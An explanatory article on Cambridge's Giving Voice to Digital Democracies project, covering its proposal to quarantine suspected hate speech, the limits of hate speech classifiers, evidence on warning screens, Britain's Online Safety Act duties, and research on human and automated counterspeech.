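# The Giving Voice to Digital Democracies project at Cambridge: quarantine, counterspeech and gender bias in language technology

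## The project and the dispute over hate speech online

Giving Voice to Digital Democracies was a research project at the University of Cambridge on the ethics and social effects of language technology, which includes voice assistants, machine translation and the automatic screening of social media posts. It began in October 2018 at the Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH). Its researchers argued that people who receive suspected hate speech should decide for themselves whether to see it, that answering hate speech has advantages over deleting it, and that engineers can correct gender bias in a translation system by adapting the trained model, without balancing all of its training data.

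CRASSH opened its announcement of the project with the example of a voter who asks a phone's assistant how to vote. The assistant might recommend the party closest to the voter's values or the one offering the best tax breaks to the company that built the assistant, and the voter could not tell which. CRASSH also listed four research questions: what form an applied ethics of such systems should take, how far social bias can be removed from them, what would best reduce the dangers of false and malicious information, and how ethical systems could have a greater positive effect on social change.

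The Humanities and Social Change International Foundation funded the project. Ian Roberts, a professor of linguistics and the principal investigator, told CRASSH that the foundation's independence was crucial because it kept researchers free of undesirable constraints. The co-investigators were Bill Byrne, a professor of electrical engineering, and Ann Copestake, a professor of computational linguistics. Marcus Tomalin managed the project. According to *Dr Marcus Tomalin*, a profile from the university's Centre for Science and Policy, he had belonged to the engineering department's Machine Intelligence Laboratory since 1998 and also directed studies in philosophy at Downing College. The two postdoctoral researchers were Shauna Concannon and Stefanie Ullmann, whose background is in empirical linguistics.

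It is unclear when the project ended, and CRASSH does not appear to have announced a closing date. The project's last dated activity seems to be a report on a September 2021 counterspeech workshop, which Ullmann wrote for CRASSH as the project's research associate.

### The case for and against forbidding it

In *Quarantining online hate speech*, Ullmann and Tomalin (2019) adopted a broad definition from the computer scientists Paula Fortuna and Sérgio Nunes, who define hate speech as language that attacks or demeans people, or incites hatred or violence against them, because of a group characteristic such as religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. It can be subtle or take the form of a joke. The law is usually narrower and varies by country. Most Western states punish some hateful expression, but the United States has no hate speech law because of the First Amendment. In Britain, a threat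 against immigrants may be a crime, but it is not strictly hate speech because being an immigrant is not a protected characteristic.

Ronald Dworkin, the American legal philosopher, opposed hate speech laws because he thought they undermined democratic legitimacy. He argued that a majority may impose a law on its opponents only if they had their say first. Suppose a citizen who despises a minority wants to argue against a law that bans discrimination in hiring. If the state silences him and then enforces the law, it coerces someone it had shut out of the debate, which weakens its authority to enforce the laws that protect the minority. This argument is harder to answer than the usual appeal to a marketplace of ideas because it doesn't require hateful opinions to have any value.

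Jeremy Waldron's reply, in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), starts with the people hate speech targets. He argued that people go about their lives, in shops and schools and on the street, relying on an assurance that others will accept them as members of society in good standing. Public vilification attacks that assurance, which is more serious than hurting someone's feelings. Against Dworkin, Waldron held that legitimacy comes in degrees, and that a narrow ban leaves the bigot free to oppose the hiring law in other words. The legal scholar Mari Matsuda denied that a state is neutral when it stays out of the matter, because it leaves the victim unprotected and in effect stateless. Ullmann and Tomalin put Judith Butler on Matsuda's side, but the passage they quote, on the state's power to draw the line between what people may and may not say, can be read at least as plausibly as a warning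 against giving the state that power.

Much turns on whether a person can say everything politically relevant without vilifying anyone. Neither side has settled that.

Online, companies have mostly replaced the state in deciding what speech to prohibit. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube wrote their own rules, signed a code of conduct with the European Commission, and remove posts that break the rules. There is a fair case for this, because deleting a post sends nobody to prison, a company can act faster than a court, and the author can still publish elsewhere. But a few companies now host a large part of public debate, so their deletions can have some of the effect that Dworkin feared from the state, under rules that the public did not vote on.

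### Was removal too late?

According to Ullmann and Tomalin, Facebook in 2019 reviewed a post only after a recipient found it offensive and reported it, so unreported posts stayed up. Facebook's moderators, who numbered about 15,000, compared the reported post with company policy and either removed it or left it up. They allowed for local norms, for satire, and for users who repeated hateful words in order to criticise them.

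Ullmann and Tomalin call this problem "Too Little Too Late". By the time a moderator looks at a post, the direct recipient, to whom the sender addressed it, has already read it, as have any indirect recipients who came across it. The moderators must then read it too. The complaint draws on the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who wants an ethics that attends first to those on the receiving end of an action. Ullmann and Tomalin also cite the legal scholar Charles Lawrence, who in 1990 compared being called a racist name to a slap in the face. If the injury is that quick, deleting the post an hour later does nothing for anyone who has read it. They therefore propose quarantine, which would hold back a suspected post until the recipient chooses whether to read it.

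The description was out of date for Facebook in 2019, though. Ullmann and Tomalin adapted their diagram from a company post of June 2017, and for that year it was about right. Of the hate speech Facebook removed in the last quarter of 2017, it found only 23.6% before a user reported it, according to the timeline in Facebook's *Hate Speech* (2020). A year later, Facebook's *How Are We Doing at Enforcing Our Community Standards?* (2018) put the share at 52%. Guy Rosen, the company's vice president for integrity, reported 65% in *An Update on How We Are Doing At Enforcing Our Community Standards* (2019), published in May, five months before the article appeared. He reported 80% in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2019 Edition* (2019), published a month after the article.

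So "reactive" is wrong if it means that Facebook waited for complaints. The underlying worry is more justified, because people can read a post before Facebook finds it, even if nobody has reported it. Rosen said that Facebook found some posts before anyone read them, but he did not claim this for all of them. Automatic removal began only in the second quarter of 2019, and it applied to posts that were identical or nearly identical to ones moderators had already removed, or that closely matched common attacks. Any other post the software flagged went to a human reviewer, and Rosen did not say that Facebook hid such posts in the meantime.

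Facebook's percentage is also a share of only the posts it removed, so it leaves out hateful posts that Facebook never found. Suppose that users write 1,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 50, of which its software found 40 first. The rate is then 80%, although 950 posts are still up. The removal of only 5% of hateful posts in this example matches leaked documents cited by Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, according to which Facebook removed only about 5% of hateful content in 2021. Facebook (2021) preferred another measure, prevalence, which is the share of all content views that are views of hate speech. It put this at 0.05%, or five views in 10,000. Prevalence comes closer to what readers experience, but it is an average over all users and does not show how much of the hate falls on a few groups.

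Outside researchers could check Twitter more directly. Tonneau and colleagues took tweets from a single day in September 2022, had native speakers label them, and checked five months later whether they were still online. Only 20.4% of the hateful tweets had gone, including those that users had deleted themselves. Tweets that called for violence were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets, whereas scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets. The complaint that removal comes "too late" therefore understates the problem, because most of the hateful tweets were still online after five months.

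In 2026 large platforms are replacing human reviewers with AI, most visibly Meta, Facebook's parent company. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI did half of Meta's content review by June, and that the company reportedly wanted more than 90% for some formats by the end of the year. In Meta's own tests, the newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. But employees told the *Guardian* that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that they should leave up, according to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026). X (formerly Twitter) dismantled much of its safety staff after Elon Musk bought it in 2022, according to *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, by the advocacy group APC.

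### How a classifier works

This kind of detection depends on classifiers, which are programs that assign texts to categories. To build one, researchers collect posts and ask people, called annotators, to label each as hateful or not. They convert each post into numbers, such as counts of its words and phrases. A training procedure then adjusts the weight of each number until the program's output comes close to the labels. The classifier gives each new post a confidence score between 0 and 1, and whoever runs it chooses the threshold above which a post counts as hateful.

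Researchers test the result on labelled posts that they kept out of the training. They count the hateful posts that the classifier flags (true positives, TP), the other posts that it flags (false positives, FP) and the hateful posts that it misses (false negatives, FN). Two ratios follow:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are hateful, and recall is the share of all hateful posts that the classifier catches. A higher threshold for flagging posts usually raises precision and lowers recall. Many papers combine the two in the F1 score, their harmonic mean (2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)). Accuracy, the proportion of correct decisions, is a poor guide when hate is rare. Tonneau and colleagues found that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. A program that never flagged anything would classify 99.71% of those tweets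 correctly but have a recall of zero.

All these scores measure agreement with the labels, which are unreliable. Ullmann and Tomalin point out that one team trains a system to find anti-Semitic statements and another to find abuse in general, so their results are hard to compare. Even when annotators share a definition, they differ over tone and satire. The annotators in the Twitter study had detailed rules based on the platform's policy. Their agreement on whether a tweet was hateful, merely offensive or neutral was still only 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

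### The 2017 result and its successors

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, tried to separate hate speech from language that is only rude. Ullmann and Tomalin cite their result as an example of what detection could then do. Davidson and colleagues drew about 25,000 tweets containing terms from Hatebase, a list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hateful. At least three paid coders labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither, and a majority agreed on a label for 24,802 tweets. By majority vote, 5% were hate speech and 76% were offensive; coders unanimously labelled 1.3% as hate speech. The classifier, a simple statistical model called logistic regression, used features such as word sequences, parts of speech and readability to score each class, and assigned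 each tweet to the class with the highest score.

Ullmann and Tomalin write that the system correctly identified 91% of the offensive tweets but only 60% of the hate speech, which they call only slightly better than chance. The 60% is right, since recall for the hate class was 0.61. The 91% is plausible, since Davidson and colleagues report that about 5% of offensive tweets were classified as hate speech. However, 0.91 is also their figure for the model's overall precision, which is a different measure.

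The remark about chance is mistaken. Guessing at random among the three classes would catch a third of the hateful tweets, and guessing in proportion to the size of the classes would catch 5%. A coin toss between "hate" and "not hate" would catch half of them, but it would flag half of all tweets, and only about 5% of those flagged would be hateful. The classifier's precision on hate was 0.44, about nine times as high.

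The precision of 0.44 is still the more worrying figure. Across the whole dataset, the model caught about 760 hateful tweets, missed about 480 and raised about 960 false alarms, so a system that held back every flagged tweet would be wrong more often than right. These figures may overstate the model's accuracy, because Davidson and colleagues trained the final version on the entire dataset and then used it to label the same tweets. The model tended to miss hate that contained no slur, and rarer kinds such as attacks on Chinese people. Its false alarms included rap lyrics and everyday speech among friends. Some of the bias came from the coders, who tended to treat racist and homophobic terms as hateful but sexist ones as merely offensive.

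Language models have improved on this, at least on test sets. In *PersonaHate* (2026), the best large open model, Llama-3.1-70B, averages 81.1% F1 over four benchmarks. A classifier several hundred times smaller comes surprisingly close, at 77.5%.

Ordinary traffic is a much harder test, and the Twitter study is the best evidence on it because its 540,000 labelled tweets include samples representative of a whole day. Tonneau and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 a definition of hate speech and asked for a yes or no on each tweet. It achieved high recall only with very low precision. None of the older classifiers combined high precision with high recall at any threshold either. Much of the difficulty arises because hateful tweets are rare. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. On a test set that is half hateful, 98% of its flags are correct. On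 100,000 tweets of which 290 are hateful, it catches 232 and raises nearly 2,000 false alarms, for a precision of about 10%. GPT-5.1 has had stronger successors, which may do better, but uncertainty among the people who supply the labels largely limits how certain any model's classifications can be.

The same classifiers are far more useful for ranking posts. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score, few enough for people to review. Tonneau and colleagues simulated human moderators reading the highest-ranked tweets first. At the staffing levels Twitter had reported, this prevented about a quarter of the engagement users had with hateful tweets. Preventing 80% of it in English would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue, compared with a maximum fine of 10% under Britain's Online Safety Act.

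## Quarantine: letting recipients decide what to see

A classifier that is wrong about most of the posts it flags is a poor basis for deleting them, but it might be good enough for quarantine, which puts a warning in front of them instead. Ullmann and Tomalin published the idea in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, online in October 2019 and in print in 2020. They wrote with future classifiers in mind and made reliable detection a condition of the scheme.

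When someone submits a post, a classifier scores it before anyone else can read it. The post appears as usual if the score is low, but if it is high, the platform holds the post and alerts the recipient. The alert shows the sender's name, the type of hate suspected and a reading on a "Hate O'Meter", a dial that runs from 0 (harmless) to 1 (extremely harmful). The recipient decides whether to read the post and, after reading it, whether to let it appear. A moderator could make these decisions instead, or a parent could for a child's account.

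Ullmann and Tomalin illustrate this with Gus Kenworthy, an American skier who came out as gay in 2015 and then received repeated homophobic abuse on his YouTube channel. A user called "White Dragon" posted one such comment under a 2018 video, and Kenworthy could read it immediately. Under quarantine, he would first have seen the sender's name, the label "homophobic" and the dial.

The quarantine approach is modelled on security software. Programmers developed simple quarantines for malicious code after the Morris worm of 1988, and email filters now treat junk mail in a similar way. Microsoft's Exchange Online Protection, for example, can score each message, move suspicious ones to a separate area and delete them after 15 days. Ullmann and Tomalin argue that hate speech is also a deliberate online harm and point out that bots generate some of it.

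The analogy works well for a private message but less well for a public post, because nobody wants a virus, but many people may want to read something that its target would rather suppress. Ullmann and Tomalin also leave open what happens if the recipient never answers the alert. They say only that the platform holds the post for a finite period. If the platform then deletes it, ignoring the alert has the same effect as refusing the post.

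Ullmann and Tomalin present quarantine as a middle course between permitting everything and prohibiting it. They explain the balance using the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative liberty, which is freedom from interference by others, and positive liberty, which is being one's own master. In their account, senders have positive liberty because they can write whatever they wish, and recipients gain negative liberty because they can choose which messages to receive. Berlin used the terms in nearly the opposite way, since speaking without interference is a standard case of negative liberty. The labels matter less than the fact that this scheme makes publication depend on the recipient, because freedom to write is worth little without freedom to publish.

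### Three methods and two neo-Nazis

Ullmann and Tomalin describe three versions, which differ in who gets the warning and is therefore slowed down by it.

Under the Bipartite Method, only the sender and the direct recipient get an alert. If both consent, everyone else sees the post without a warning. This method creates the least friction. The Multipartite Method creates the most, because every indirect recipient also gets an alert and has to agree before reading, even after the sender and the direct recipient have consented. The Elective Method lets users decide how much friction to accept by choosing in their settings which kinds of hate they want to be warned about, such as racist or homophobic posts.

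To test these methods, Ullmann and Tomalin imagine a neo-Nazi who posts anti-Semitic material on another neo-Nazi's public page. Both men get an alert and consent. Under the Bipartite Method, the post then appears with no warning, and a Jewish visitor to the page reads it unprepared, because only the two men who wanted the post had a say. Under the Multipartite Method, every visitor gets a warning, and under the Elective Method, only those who have asked for one do.

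The result is the same when a neo-Nazi posts on his own page, where he is both sender and direct recipient. This case must be very common, because a lot of hate speech is about a group and addressed to nobody in particular. The Bipartite Method would only ask the author to confirm. The Elective Method seems the best of the three, since it protects bystanders who want protection and leaves the rest alone.

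In all three versions, the post stays public unless the platform removes it under its ordinary rules, and Ullmann and Tomalin would keep those rules. A warning could spare the visitor the sudden injury that Lawrence compared to a slap. It does much less to address Waldron's concern about whether members of a minority can rely on others to accept them, because the visitor knows that the neighbours can still read the post.

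### A prototype and its false alarms

In May 2020 CRASSH announced a working demonstration by Nicholas Foong, a fourth-year engineering student whom Tomalin supervised. In a simulated social media feed, the app blurred posts it flagged as offensive until the user chose to read them. Foong said the system correctly identified up to 91% of offensive posts. It took up 9 MB on an Android phone and needed no internet connection.

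This student engineering project tested detection and display. The app did not hold back any post before publication, and CRASSH reported no measurement of whether it spared anyone distress.

CRASSH also did not say how many harmless posts the app blurred, and without that number the 91% is hard to interpret. In a hypothetical feed of 10,000 posts, 100 of them hateful, a classifier with 91% recall that wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts would catch 91 hateful posts and flag 495 harmless ones. Its precision would be 91 / (91 + 495), or about 16%. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless posts, it would flag 99 of them and its precision would rise to about 48%, so more than half of the blurred posts would still be harmless. This feed also contains over three times the proportion of hate that Tonneau and colleagues found on Twitter.

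In Foong's app, a false alarm only requires an extra tap from the reader. In the full scheme, it delays a harmless post until somebody approves it. Behrensen (2023), in *Improving AI-mediated Hate Speech Detection*, cites research showing that detectors penalise Black Americans and queer people for using slurs they have reclaimed. A quarantine built on such a detector would disproportionately delay posts by some of the people it is supposed to protect.

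### Who still judges the speech?

The Hate O'Meter has a basic flaw. Ullmann and Tomalin take its reading from the classifier's confidence that a post is hateful, which is different from how hateful the post is. A crude insult containing a well-known slur might score 0.99, while a politely worded case for expelling a minority might score 0.6. A reader who trusted the dial would think the second post was milder and open it. The University of Cambridge's December 2019 news story, *Online hate speech could be contained like a computer virus, say researchers*, repeats the confusion by describing the score first as a likelihood and then as a measure of severity. Measuring severity would require a model trained on annotators' ratings of how bad each post is.

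Quarantine still requires someone to define hate speech, label the training posts and set the threshold, so CRASSH also overstated when it claimed that the system removes the need for companies or governments to decide which messages are acceptable. Ullmann and Tomalin told the university that users could adjust the system like a sensitivity dial. Users would then set the threshold, but whoever built the classifier would still control the definition and the labels.

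A platform could also let users choose who labels posts. In 2024 Bluesky, a social network, introduced a system that lets users subscribe to labelling services run by other people and choose, for each label, whether to hide a post, put a warning on it or show it. This adds a choice of labeller to the Elective Method, and it answers the objection better than anything in the original article.

The recipient's veto is a more serious problem. Suppose a critic replies to a minister, quoting and condemning the minister's remarks about a minority. If the classifier flags the quotation and the minister refuses the post, no one else ever reads it. Tomalin told the university that the system "doesn't stop people posting or viewing what they like". This is true of Foong's blur, but the article's own diagram includes an outcome in which the post does not appear. Many platforms already let people turn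 off or delete comments under their own posts, but there is little reason to extend that power using a classifier that may be wrong most of the time. The simplest fix is to drop the veto and let recipients control only what they themselves see.

Ullmann and Tomalin also concede that their scheme handles only text. They describe a 2013 Facebook meme whose caption, on its own, could have passed for a joke about family planning, but which accompanied a violently misogynistic picture. This limitation matters less now, because current AI models can process pictures and words together. Coded language may be a more lasting problem. Behrensen gives the example of far-right Germans who refer to refugees with a word meaning "golden nugget". Hateful users can change their code words faster than annotators can learn them.

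Behrensen worries most, however, about what happens if detection becomes good. A system that can recognise coded racism can also recognise the coded language that dissidents in China or Iran use to get past the censor, and governments there already describe criticism as extremism or support for terrorism. Companies are tempted to do the same. Behrensen calls this a genuine dilemma, because the same improvement in detection that makes platforms more usable also makes censorship more efficient.

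The risk of censorship is now a somewhat weaker reason to hold back research on hate speech detection. General language models will apply whatever definition a user types in, as GPT-5.1 did for Tonneau and colleagues, so a censor has less need of a specialised detector. The risk is a better argument against building a system that holds posts before publication. Such a system already relies on someone to approve or refuse each post, and a government could give that job to its own official. A filter that runs on the reader's phone would be much less useful to a censor.

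### Do warnings help?

Instagram covers graphic photographs with a blur and a warning, much as Foong's app covers hateful text, and a group of psychologists based mainly at Flinders University in Australia has tested whether this works. In *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat* (Bridgland, Bellet and Takarangi, 2022), 80% to 85% of participants uncovered a blurred image or said that they would. People with more severe symptoms of conditions such as depression were no more likely to leave it covered. The tendency to look does not seem to wear off quickly. In *To look or not to look* (Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi, 2024), many people who were shown a series of covered images kept uncovering them.

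For *A nervous wait* (2023), 263 American adults spent five minutes with a simulated Instagram feed that hid negative images behind warning screens. On average they uncovered 70.7% of these images, and their anxiety rose. Those who uncovered every image did not end up significantly more anxious than those who left some covered, so the researchers suspected that the screens themselves were raising anxiety. Two further experiments removed the choice to uncover images. One showed some participants only the warning screens, and the other showed negative images with or without a screen beforehand. Anxiety rose among people who saw the screens, whether or not they also saw the images, and the warnings brought no emotional benefit to those who saw both.

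The alert itself is a real difficulty for the claim that quarantine prevents harm. When Kenworthy gets an alert about a homophobic message from White Dragon, he already knows that a stranger has insulted him for being gay, and he then has to wonder what the message says.

These results may not apply to hate speech. The participants were paid volunteers looking at pictures of other people's misfortunes, and someone who is curious about a gruesome photograph may not be curious about insults they receive many times a day. People with personal experience of a subject can also value being able to choose whether to look. Interviewees in *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* said that blurs and warnings gave them that choice, and one described scrolling past. They wanted the warning to name the subject, which a quarantine alert does. Even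 in *A nervous wait*, people left almost three in ten of the negative images covered. The evidence so far supports quarantine better as a way of giving people a choice than as a way of reducing their distress.

Friction may affect the sender more. Ullmann and Tomalin suggest that posting hate would become tiresome if every attempt set off an alert. Twitter tested something similar in a randomised experiment, asking people to reconsider replies that looked offensive before sending them. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico reported in *Reconsidering Tweets* (2022) that people who got the prompt posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than those who did not. The effect was modest, but the prompt left everyone free to post.

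Reddit has quarantined whole communities, rather than single posts, since 2015. Visitors must click through a warning, Reddit stops promoting the community, and the restriction ends only after a successful appeal. Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues studied two cases in *Quarantined!* (2022), the anti-feminist forum r/TheRedPill and the pro-Trump forum r/The_Donald. The flow of new users fell by 79.5% and 58% respectively, while existing members used as much misogynistic and racist language as before. The warning may not explain the whole drop, since the forums also became harder to find. Still, the result suggests that the Multipartite Method would not change the two neo-Nazis' minds but might reduce their audience.

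Tomalin (2023) returned to online friction in *Rethinking online friction in the information society*, this time without focusing on hate speech. The paper distinguishes friction that users choose from friction imposed on them, and friction that impedes from friction that merely distracts. It argues that a future without friction would be "profoundly disturbing". *The case against efficiency* (2026), by other researchers, argues that friction could reduce toxic content without censorship, and proposes experiments to find out how.

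### User controls and the Online Safety Act

Filters that users set for themselves are now common, with mixed results. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, found that 38% of social media users who had tried content controls said their experience improved (*Fewer than half of social media users find content controls effective*, 2024). Almost half noticed no change, and 2% said it got worse.

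Software could also rewrite a post instead of hiding it. Ullmann and Tomalin considered older versions of this, such as replacing letters in a slur with asterisks, and found them too crude. They cited a comedian's homophobic tweet about stopping his son from playing with a doll's house, which contained no slur for a filter to catch. Language models can now rephrase whole sentences, and *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) argues for letting people set personal boundaries and transforming content that crosses them. Its preliminary study involved twelve people who found otherwise ordinary posts distressing because of a phobia, a trauma or something similar. Hate speech is harder to handle this way, because the reader of a softened threat might not realise it was a threat.

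Britain is preparing to require something close to the Elective Method. Section 15 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires the largest platforms, so far as is proportionate, to offer adults features that either reduce their chances of encountering certain content or "alert the user" to it. This content includes abuse and incitement to hatred based on race, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability or gender reassignment. The list again does not include immigration status. The platforms must also ask registered adults, as early as possible, whether they want to keep the default settings, and must let them filter out users who have not verified their identity.

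In July 2026 Ofcom proposed how this should work. Under the draft measures in its *Summary of each section* (2026), platforms would decide which posts count as abuse or hate, and adults could choose not to see them, or to see them behind a warning or a blur. Platforms would therefore still make the judgement that CRASSH hoped to take away from them. The duties cover services such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and Reddit, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation*, but they do not apply until the final code is in force. Ofcom has promised to publish the code by mid-2027.

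The draft also exempts a platform from offering the warning or the filter for hateful posts if its terms of service prohibit all the content that the duties cover, including material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The platform would still have to let users block and mute accounts, turn off comments and filter out unverified users. But it could prohibit hate speech in its terms, leave most of it online, as Twitter did in 2022, and not have to warn users about any of it.

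## Counterspeech: answering hate speech, by people and by machine

When a platform leaves a hateful post online, anyone who sees it can answer it. According to The Future of Free Speech's *A Toolkit on Using Counterspeech to Tackle Online Hate Speech*, the Dangerous Speech Project, an American research group, defines counterspeech as a direct reply to hateful or harmful speech that tries to undermine it. The group distinguishes this from a counternarrative, which opposes a view without replying to anyone in particular, such as a feminist essay against misogyny.

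The Cambridge researchers made their case for counterspeech at a workshop that Ullmann organised on 29 September 2021. In the workshop's announcement (Cambridge Language Sciences, 2021), the organisers doubted that removing hate speech was the best response, even if platforms removed more of it. Shane Weisz, a master's student whom Tomalin supervised, listed the usual reasons for preferring counterspeech in *Automating Counterspeech in Dialogue Systems* (2022). Anyone can reply, and a reply silences nobody. Deletion comes after the victim has read the post, and banned users can go elsewhere. Many people whom Twitter had blocked, for example, went to Gab, a more permissive network. Ullmann and Tomalin later collected chapters by linguists, philosophers, legal scholars and engineers in the open-access book *Counterspeech* (2024).

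The objection about timing applies equally to counterspeech, because a reply also comes after the victim has read the post, and it leaves the post up. But a neighbour who publicly objects to the abuse gives its targets back some of the assurance that Waldron wanted to protect, which deletion and quarantine do not.

Jacob Mchangama and Natalie Alkiviadou make the legal argument in the book. According to a summary by The Future of Free Speech, which Mchangama founded, they criticise governments for pressing companies to remove hate speech quickly or face steep fines. They also point to a correlation between the worldwide decline of free speech and companies' growing power to remove content, and want regulation to promote counternarratives instead. The correlation is weak evidence, since free speech can decline for many other reasons. The argument about fines is stronger, because a company that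 risks a fine only for leaving a post up will tend to delete in doubtful cases. But Twitter left most hate speech online in 2022, so it was hardly deleting too much.

### Bystanders

People who post racist abuse have often made up their minds, but counterspeech may still influence others who read the exchange. In a talk at CRASSH, Ullmann (2022) said that the great power of counterspeech lies in its effect on bystanders, and that people who see somebody intervene are less likely to use harmful language themselves. The idea is that readers infer from a discussion what its members will tolerate, so when nobody objects to hateful comments, further ones seem normal.

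The workshop's opening speaker, Amalia Álvarez-Benjumea, had already tested this with Fabian Winter, and their result favours removal. In *Normative Change and Culture of Hate*, published in 2018, they had people join online discussions that already contained other people's comments. Participants were significantly less likely to write hate speech when the researchers had deleted some of the earlier hateful comments. Replies that rebuked those comments had no such clear effect. Participants seem to have been influenced more by how much hate they saw than by whether anyone had objected to it. On a real platform, a counterspeaker can reduce the amount of hate on the page only by persuading people to delete what they wrote.

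Ullmann preferred counterspeech partly for practical reasons. In an interview with CRASSH about the book, she recalled the project's quarantine application and said that the strategies with the most appeal were always "the ones users can easily deploy themselves". Anyone with an account can reply to hate speech, but a platform or developer has to build a quarantine system. Counterspeech's availability is very useful when platforms do little, though it doesn't make counterspeech effective.

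### What to say

Susan Benesch and colleagues at the Dangerous Speech Project were among the first to study counterspeech systematically. In 2016 they classified the strategies people used on Twitter and examined conversations in which a reply had worked. According to Weisz's summary, the best strategies for changing what a hateful speaker says included empathy and affiliation, humour, and warnings about consequences. The researchers advised against a hostile tone and against trying to silence the speaker. Because they studied successful replies, they could not tell how often the same strategies fail.

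In *The Philosophy of Counter Language*, a chapter of the Cambridge book, Caponetto and Cepollaro (2023) explain why replying that a statement is false often leaves its implication unchallenged. Suppose a man sees an acquaintance, Sarah, in a large car and tells his friends that her husband will no doubt park it for her. A friend who answers "I don't think so" denies only the prediction about the husband, and could still add that Sarah drives very well for a woman. Unless somebody objects to the implication that women drive badly, the conversation continues as if everyone accepted it. Jokes about women drivers become easier to make, and a man who was about to say that his girlfriend taught him to drive may decide not to.

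A denial such as "that's not true" also does little against slurs, because it doesn't address their main harm, which is that they assign people a lower status.

The philosopher Rae Langton, who took part in the workshop, calls the alternative "blocking". The friend asks whether the man assumes that Sarah can't park because she is a woman. The man must defend the idea openly or drop it. Even if he wins the argument, the others have noticed what he was asking them to accept. But the friend has stated the stereotype aloud, and there is evidence that people are more likely to believe an association when it comes to mind easily. The friend has also accused the man of sexism when he said nothing openly sexist, which may provoke retaliation.

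Caponetto and Cepollaro's own contribution is "bending", in which the friend pretends to have understood something harmless. He agrees that Sarah should give her husband parking lessons, since her husband is so bad at it. The man can play along without embarrassment, and the stereotype never enters the conversation. Bending depends on a shared norm against open sexism. The neo-Nazi's page in Ullmann and Tomalin's example has no norm against anti-Semitism, so its author would probably state the hateful part outright.

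Silence can work too, if the speaker expected a response. When a man invites his friends to comment on a woman's driving and none of them does, he can tell that they disapprove. This is much harder online, where disapproving silence looks the same as nobody having read the post. Caponetto and Cepollaro also include statements made in advance, such as a government's repeated affirmation of equality. These can make bigotry harder to express without repeating any stereotype. They think it is a mistake to ask which strategy is best, because so much depends on who is speaking. A woman who contradicts a sexist remark is more likely than a man to be called humourless, and a Black man who confronts a racist may risk violence.

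### Weisz's system

Tomalin, James Roy and Weisz wrote the book's chapter on automating counterspeech. Weisz had built such a system, AutoCounterspeech, for his 2022 master's thesis in Cambridge's engineering department, so the results below are student work done under a member of the project. Tomalin wrote in the Conversation article *Meta's AI chatbot hates Mark Zuckerberg* that the system's strategies included humour, presenting facts and pointing out hypocrisy.

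Weisz started from DialoGPT, a conversational model that Microsoft had trained on 147 million Reddit conversations. Its 345 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, make it tiny by current standards. Without further training, it tended to agree with hateful comments. When Weisz entered a comment that Muslims were not welcome, it agreed and added, "I don't know why you're being downvoted." Earlier researchers had suggested that this happens because people often avoid hateful comments online unless they agree with them, so a model trained on the replies learns mostly agreement.

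He then fine-tuned the model on pairs of hateful comments and good replies. If h is the comment and c₁, c₂, … cₙ are the words or word fragments of the reply, the model gives the whole reply the probability

P(c | h) = P(c₁ | h) × P(c₂ | h, c₁) × … × P(cₙ | h, c₁, …, cₙ₋₁)

and training adjusts the parameters to make this probability higher for the replies in the dataset.

Weisz did this in two stages. The first used about 41,600 pairs of posts from Gab and replies written by paid online workers. The second used MultiCONAN, a set of 5,000 pairs produced under trained staff from the charity Stop Hate UK and covering hatred of Jews, Muslims, migrants, women, disabled people and others. Weisz kept 500 of these pairs for testing and made sure that none of their hateful comments appeared in the training data, which some earlier researchers had neglected to do.

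His toxicity measure gave a reply the full score if it contained a phrase such as "I agree" or "You're right". Otherwise, the score came from a separate toxicity classifier. Variety was the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number of words.

| Source of the replies | Average toxicity | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, unchanged | 60.1% | 24.4% |
| Fine-tuned on MultiCONAN only | 12.9% | 22.3% |
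| Fine-tuned on Gab, then MultiCONAN | 12.8% | 21.7% |
| Stop Hate UK | 9.3% | 56.8% |

The fall in toxicity is large, but the starting figure exaggerates it somewhat. Weisz required every reply to have at least 20 tokens (words or parts of words), and found that a long minimum pushed the unchanged model towards its stock sentence about downvoting. Nearly all of the improvement came from the charity's data. The Gab stage lowered toxicity by only a tenth of a point, but it also brought the replies slightly closer to the charity's, and in one case the system no longer repeated a racial slur from the comment it was answering.

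The system's replies were also monotonous, and many contained "There is no evidence that" or "It is not true that". Weisz attributed much of this to the search procedure, which looks for the most probable reply and therefore favours bland ones. Both phrases are plain denials. Caponetto and Cepollaro consider that strategy weak against hints and liable to reinforce a stereotype by repeating it.

Fine-tuning also made the system argumentative. On 6,000 ordinary Reddit conversations, just under 15% of its replies began "I don't think it's fair to" and almost 10% began "There is no evidence that". When one comment called a football match the best drama of the World Cup so far, the system replied that it wasn't fair to say so.

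### Equal medians, unequal means

Weisz then asked 36 people to rate two replies to each of 30 hateful comments, one from the system and one from Stop Hate UK, on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). A 3 meant that the reply disagreed appropriately but might be generic, and a 4 meant that it disagreed appropriately and was specific. He averaged the 36 ratings of each reply. The medians of these averages were nearly equal, at 3.38 for the system and 3.42 for the charity, but the means were further apart, at 3.15 and 3.39.

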